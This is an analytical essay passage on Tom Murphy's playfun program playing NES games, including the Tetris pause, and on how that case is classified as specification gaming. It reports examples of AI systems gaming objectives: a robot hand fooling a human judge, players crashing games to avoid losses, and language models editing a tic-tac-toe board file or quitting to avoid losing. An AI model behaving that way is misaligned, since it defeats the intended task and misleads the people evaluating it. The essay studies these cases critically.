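Murphy also used Super Mario Bros. for tuning, and even added backtracking because of a single ledge. He was open about this and called overfitting the finishing blow for any machine learning algorithm. His results in this game show that the programs can be made to play it, but not that the method is general. Mario failed in World 1-3, which comes closest to a fair test within the game because it was not in the recording and playfun had not been stuck there for weeks.

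Murphy didn't measure playfun against another program. On the speedrunning forum, an emulator programmer called Nach objected that BisqBot, an earlier program, had got several worlds into Super Mario Bros. while playfun reached only 1-3. Patashu replied that BisqBot's author had to tell it that things like moving right, getting power-ups and taking warp pipes were good and that dying was bad. Playfun had to work out its own goals from a recording. Both points are fair, but the forum members gave no details of BisqBot's runs or how much computing time it used.

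A more useful comparison would have kept playfun's search and replaced learnfun's objectives with a simple hand-written one, such as Mario's world, level and horizontal position. If Mario had then got much further, that would have suggested the inferred objectives were the weak part. Murphy also did not remove backtracking, motif reweighting or the mutated futures one at a time to see whether play got worse.

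Murphy thought that an improved version could get quite far into Super Mario Bros. but probably couldn't finish it. Patashu was more hopeful, and expected that a program that looked a little further ahead and avoided death more strongly could beat simple NES platform games. Murphy doubted that it could get through Worlds 7-4 and 8-4, where the player has to work out a puzzling route as well as run right and avoid obstacles. He recalled that children of his generation needed help from the magazine *Nintendo Power* to find the way. The program had already had trouble at the coin ledge, which required only a single turn to the left, with the way forward just below.

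Murphy wrote that he would keep trying World 1-3, but his later videos focused on other games. Going To Maine posted the second one in August 2013, and its title lists The Legend of Zelda, Punch-Out and the stock market. In *‘Playfun’ is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games*, Dennis Scimeca counted three videos and described playfun's runs in Gradius and Zelda. Neither reported any further progress by Mario.

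## Tetris and the other games

Murphy also tried the programs on six other games and said that "some games work even better than Mario and some are a disaster." For each game, he recorded himself playing briefly, ran the programs with the settings he had tuned for Super Mario Bros., and reported the first result. These results are a fairer test than Super Mario Bros. because he didn't adjust the programs for each new game, and the paper includes every game he tried. But both programs make random choices, so a single run can't show how much the outcome depends on chance.

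### Five games, from platforms to colouring

Hudson's Adventure Island is a platform game like Super Mario Bros., in which Master Higgins runs to the right. It has fewer obstacles, and people find it hard mainly because it is fast, but speed doesn't matter to a program that can spend about half a minute on each decision. Higgins cleared several levels. He bumped into rocks until his health was nearly gone and then avoided damage, and he aimed at enemies that had not yet appeared on the screen. Like Mario, he sometimes jumped into holes. He lost his last life in a cave when he jumped into a skull surrounded by fireballs.

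In Pac-Man the player clears a maze of dots while avoiding four ghosts. Playfun was very good at avoiding the ghosts. Pac-Man chased them down corridors and turned directly into their path, because playfun had already tested these moves in the emulator and the ghosts had changed direction in time. At one point he slipped into a tiny gap between two ghosts and out again, twice. But he often ignored nearby dots, which Murphy found hard to explain, and he wandered so far from the remaining ones that none of playfun's futures reached them. With nothing left to raise the objectives, he ran into the ghosts and died on the first level with 13 dots to go. Murphy thought a good planner could probably solve the game using only the score, which suggests that the search was more at fault here than the objectives.

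The Karate Kid begins with a tournament against four opponents. Murphy recorded 1,644 frames, enough for the first two. Playfun used up its special kicks immediately and often punched when the opponent was out of reach or behind the player. It still reached the final opponent, but both fighters hit zero health at the same moment, and the game awards ties to the computer. Playfun got further than the recording even though winning requires lowering the opponent's health, and learnfun's objectives can't express lowering a number. The punches and kicks in Murphy's motifs may have been enough to beat weak opponents without much guidance.

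Murphy was surprised that playfun could play Bubble Bobble at all. The player controls a dinosaur called Bub, who traps monsters in bubbles and pops them to clear a series of single-screen caves. The game has no steady direction of travel and offers few quick rewards. Playfun wasted Bub's first lives, which Murphy attributed to the game returning Bub to his starting corner so soon after a death that dying looks like a fast way to get there. Later, Bub bounced on his own bubbles and shot monsters while facing away from them, a move Murphy hadn't known was possible. He reached level 5, although the recording playfun was trained on stops at the beginning of level 4.

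On Bub's last life, playfun began to pause the game when he was in trouble. One pause lasted about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while playfun went through its futures. When a good one came up by chance, playfun resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy ended the run on level 5 partly because the pauses had become so frequent.

Playfun could pause Bubble Bobble because a player has to press START twice to get into the game, and the second press ended up among the motifs. In the README reproduced on ecosyste.ms, Murphy suggests editing a recording so that START appears for a single frame at the beginning, and leaves users to decide whether this is cheating. He warns that if playfun pauses a lot, "it probably has no idea what it's doing."

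Color a Dinosaur, the fifth game, has no score and no way to lose. Playfun coloured two dinosaurs more or less at random. This is weak evidence about the method, since a person would also struggle to find a goal in the game.

### What happened in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a well ten squares wide. The player turns them and moves them sideways to complete horizontal lines, which then disappear. The game ends when the stack reaches the top.

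Nintendo's version of Tetris opens with several menus, so the motifs again included START. Playfun kept entering a menu and returning to the title screen, and it took several seconds to begin a game. Murphy judged its placement of the pieces to be worse than random, and it completed no lines.

Murphy thought this happened because the game gives a few points for placing a piece, so every piece that lands looks like progress. His graph of the learned objectives supports this. Many of them jump at moments he took to be pieces landing, and some go up every time, which suggests they include the score. Under such objectives, the system reliably gains by landing the next piece quickly, wherever it lands.

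A completed line is worth far more points, but playfun's objectives can only reflect this if one of its futures completes a line. On an empty board, at least three pieces must land side by side to fill the ten squares of a line. A future is unlikely to do this because it lasts at most 13 seconds and consists largely of random ten-frame motifs. Until a line is complete, placing pieces neatly earns no more points than piling them up messily. As the board filled up, the play began to look slightly more like Tetris, probably because some of the futures now reached the end of the game.

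Playfun paused Tetris just before the next piece would have ended the game, and did not resume. Murphy wrote, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play," borrowing a line from the film *WarGames*.

### Why playfun left the game paused

Murphy doesn't explain the Tetris pause, but his explanation of the pauses in Bubble Bobble probably applies to it. He thought a paused game looked like modest progress because some values, such as the position in the music, kept rising. The objectives for Tetris also appeared to include frame counters. If these kept running during a pause, staying paused would bring small, steady gains, while any future that resumed the game would soon reach game over. Murphy published no scores from that moment, so this is an inference.

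As a hypothetical example of how the choice might work, suppose the game is already paused, 30 of the 40 futures contain no START press, and the other ten contain one. A future that ends with the game paused raises the objectives by 2 because of the counters, and losing lowers them. Only futures that raise the objectives count towards a move's optimistic score.

- Pressing nothing leaves the game paused in 30 futures, so this move scores 30 × 2 = 60.
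- Pressing START resumes the game, which is then lost unless a future pauses it again in time. At most ten futures do, so this move scores no more than 10 × 2 = 20.

Playfun therefore presses nothing. Ten frames later it makes the same comparison with the pieces in exactly the same place, and stays paused again.

In Bubble Bobble, one of the 30 futures without START might kill three monsters if the game resumed, raising the objectives by 50. Pressing START would then score up to 70 (50 + 20), beating the 60 for waiting. Each round of waiting also lets playfun try new random endings while Bub is safe. In Tetris, waiting could not help because the next piece would end the game wherever it went.

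This account also explains why playfun paused so late. Earlier in the game, it could raise the score by landing another piece, which would usually be worth more than letting the counters run. The account's weakest point is its assumption that losing lowers the objectives, since a counter might keep rising after the game is over. But Patashu noted on the speedrunning forum that some counters may stop when a character is dying, so a loss could also score worse than a pause for that reason.

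Neither program contains an instruction to survive or avoid losing. Playfun found the pause by trying button presses in the emulator during the one game of Tetris that Murphy reports, not by learning over many games. It does adjust the weights of its motifs during a run, which may have made "press nothing" more common once the game was paused. Playfun runs until someone stops it, so the game stayed paused only as long as Murphy let the program continue.

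### From a forum discussion to a list of examples

Readers on LessWrong discussed the paper in April 2013 and disagreed about what it had to do with AI safety. One commenter asked whether it counted as research on friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals agree with human ones. The commenter argued that the programs learn a goal from a person's behaviour before pursuing it, and don't just pursue a goal in strange ways. Games could therefore serve as a practical test of such learning, the commenter suggested, and Murphy already had an imperfect but working solution.

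Another commenter replied that nothing about the program was friendly. The commenter saw its main use as showing how alien a simple maximising process is compared with the way people think, and as an answer to anyone who insists that their own AI would never do something so stupid. The commenter added that a simpler and more elegant design is more likely to do such things.

The first commenter made a good point about testing, since people know what winning at Tetris means and can easily see when an inferred goal is wrong. But Murphy didn't measure how closely his objectives matched the games' real goals, so the paper is closer to an idea for a benchmark than a finished one. The reply describes the Tetris run well, but a few games played by one program can't show that simpler designs fail more often.

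A third reader argued that playfun would still pause even if it searched far enough ahead to complete lines. This seems right for a position that is already lost, where pausing would still score better than losing. A stronger search would mainly make such positions less common.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, later included the example in a collection of cases of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." By then, Krakovna and her colleagues had gathered about 60 examples from earlier lists and other researchers.

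A copy of the collection, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has three entries about playfun. "Tetris pass" reports that playfun pauses the game indefinitely to avoid losing. "Dying to Teleport" reports that it deliberately dies in Bubble Bobble to reach the place where the game revives Bub. Both are close to what Murphy wrote, but "to avoid losing" and "deliberately" suggest a purpose that the program doesn't have, since it only picks the button presses that score best.

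The third entry, "Player Disappearance", comes from Murphy's third video, released in 2014, which covers Gradius, pinball and ice hockey. According to the list, playfun was about to lose at ice hockey when it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw. Unlike pausing, this changed the course of a game that was still going on.

Some of the other entries involve a penalty for losing. In one from 2008, researchers evolved AI players for a strategy game and were more likely to delete those that lost. Several players developed ways to crash the game. Selection over many games favoured crashing because it prevented a loss, whereas playfun went through no such selection in Tetris.

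### Whether the pause is specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues include learned goals in their account, so it can apply to Tetris, where nobody specified a goal and learnfun inferred one from Murphy's recording. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It hovered between the camera and the object instead, and the person judging it thought it had succeeded. Krakovna and colleagues also count the environment as part of the specification, which would cover a START button that can stop the game at any time.

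Playfun's pause fits the wording of the definition, since it probably kept the objectives rising without achieving anything Murphy wanted. But it is a borderline case, because every other move would have lost the game, so playfun gave up no good outcome by pausing. In another example, by contrast, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over and collected the reward, although it could have stacked the blocks.

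The careless stacking earlier in the game is a better example of specification gaming, though the list doesn't mention it. Each piece that landed added points, and playfun collected them in a way that ruined its chances of completing a line. But the search may have been partly to blame. If the objectives included the score, they would also have favoured a completed line, but playfun never found one. This matters because Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the algorithm. As with Super Mario Bros., a run with a hand-written objective would have helped to separate the effects of the learned objectives from those of the search.

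The pauses in Bubble Bobble make the classification even harder, because pausing helped Bub and a spectator might call it clever. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and say there is no objective way to distinguish the two. Playfun used START the same way in Tetris and Bubble Bobble, and the result depended on whether there was a good way to continue.

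### How people tell the story now

The Tetris pause still appears in introductions to AI safety. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that AI models trained to play Tetris pause just before they lose, because a player who never loses gets no negative feedback. They cite Murphy's paper, but that paper describes something different.

Murphy reported a single game of Tetris, and he didn't train a model to play it. The explanation that the program paused because of negative feedback is partly right, because the futures in which the game ended probably scored badly and pausing avoided them. But it leaves out the rising counters, which probably made waiting look like progress, and it wrongly suggests that the program had received feedback on earlier losses.

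Grey and Segerie also compare the Tetris pause to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. The rats had learned from repeated rewards that the lever was worth pressing, whereas playfun can test a button press in the emulator before choosing it. They also compare the pause to an AI that was asked to design a rail network without crashes and stopped all the trains. The effect is similarly comic, but someone had explicitly asked that AI to prevent crashes.

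*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes behaviour much closer to the usual version of the Tetris story. In its experiments, language models played tic-tac-toe with access to the files that ran the game. Many cheated by editing the file that stored the board. When the prompt told them not to lose, they often left the game, because any further move might have led to a loss.
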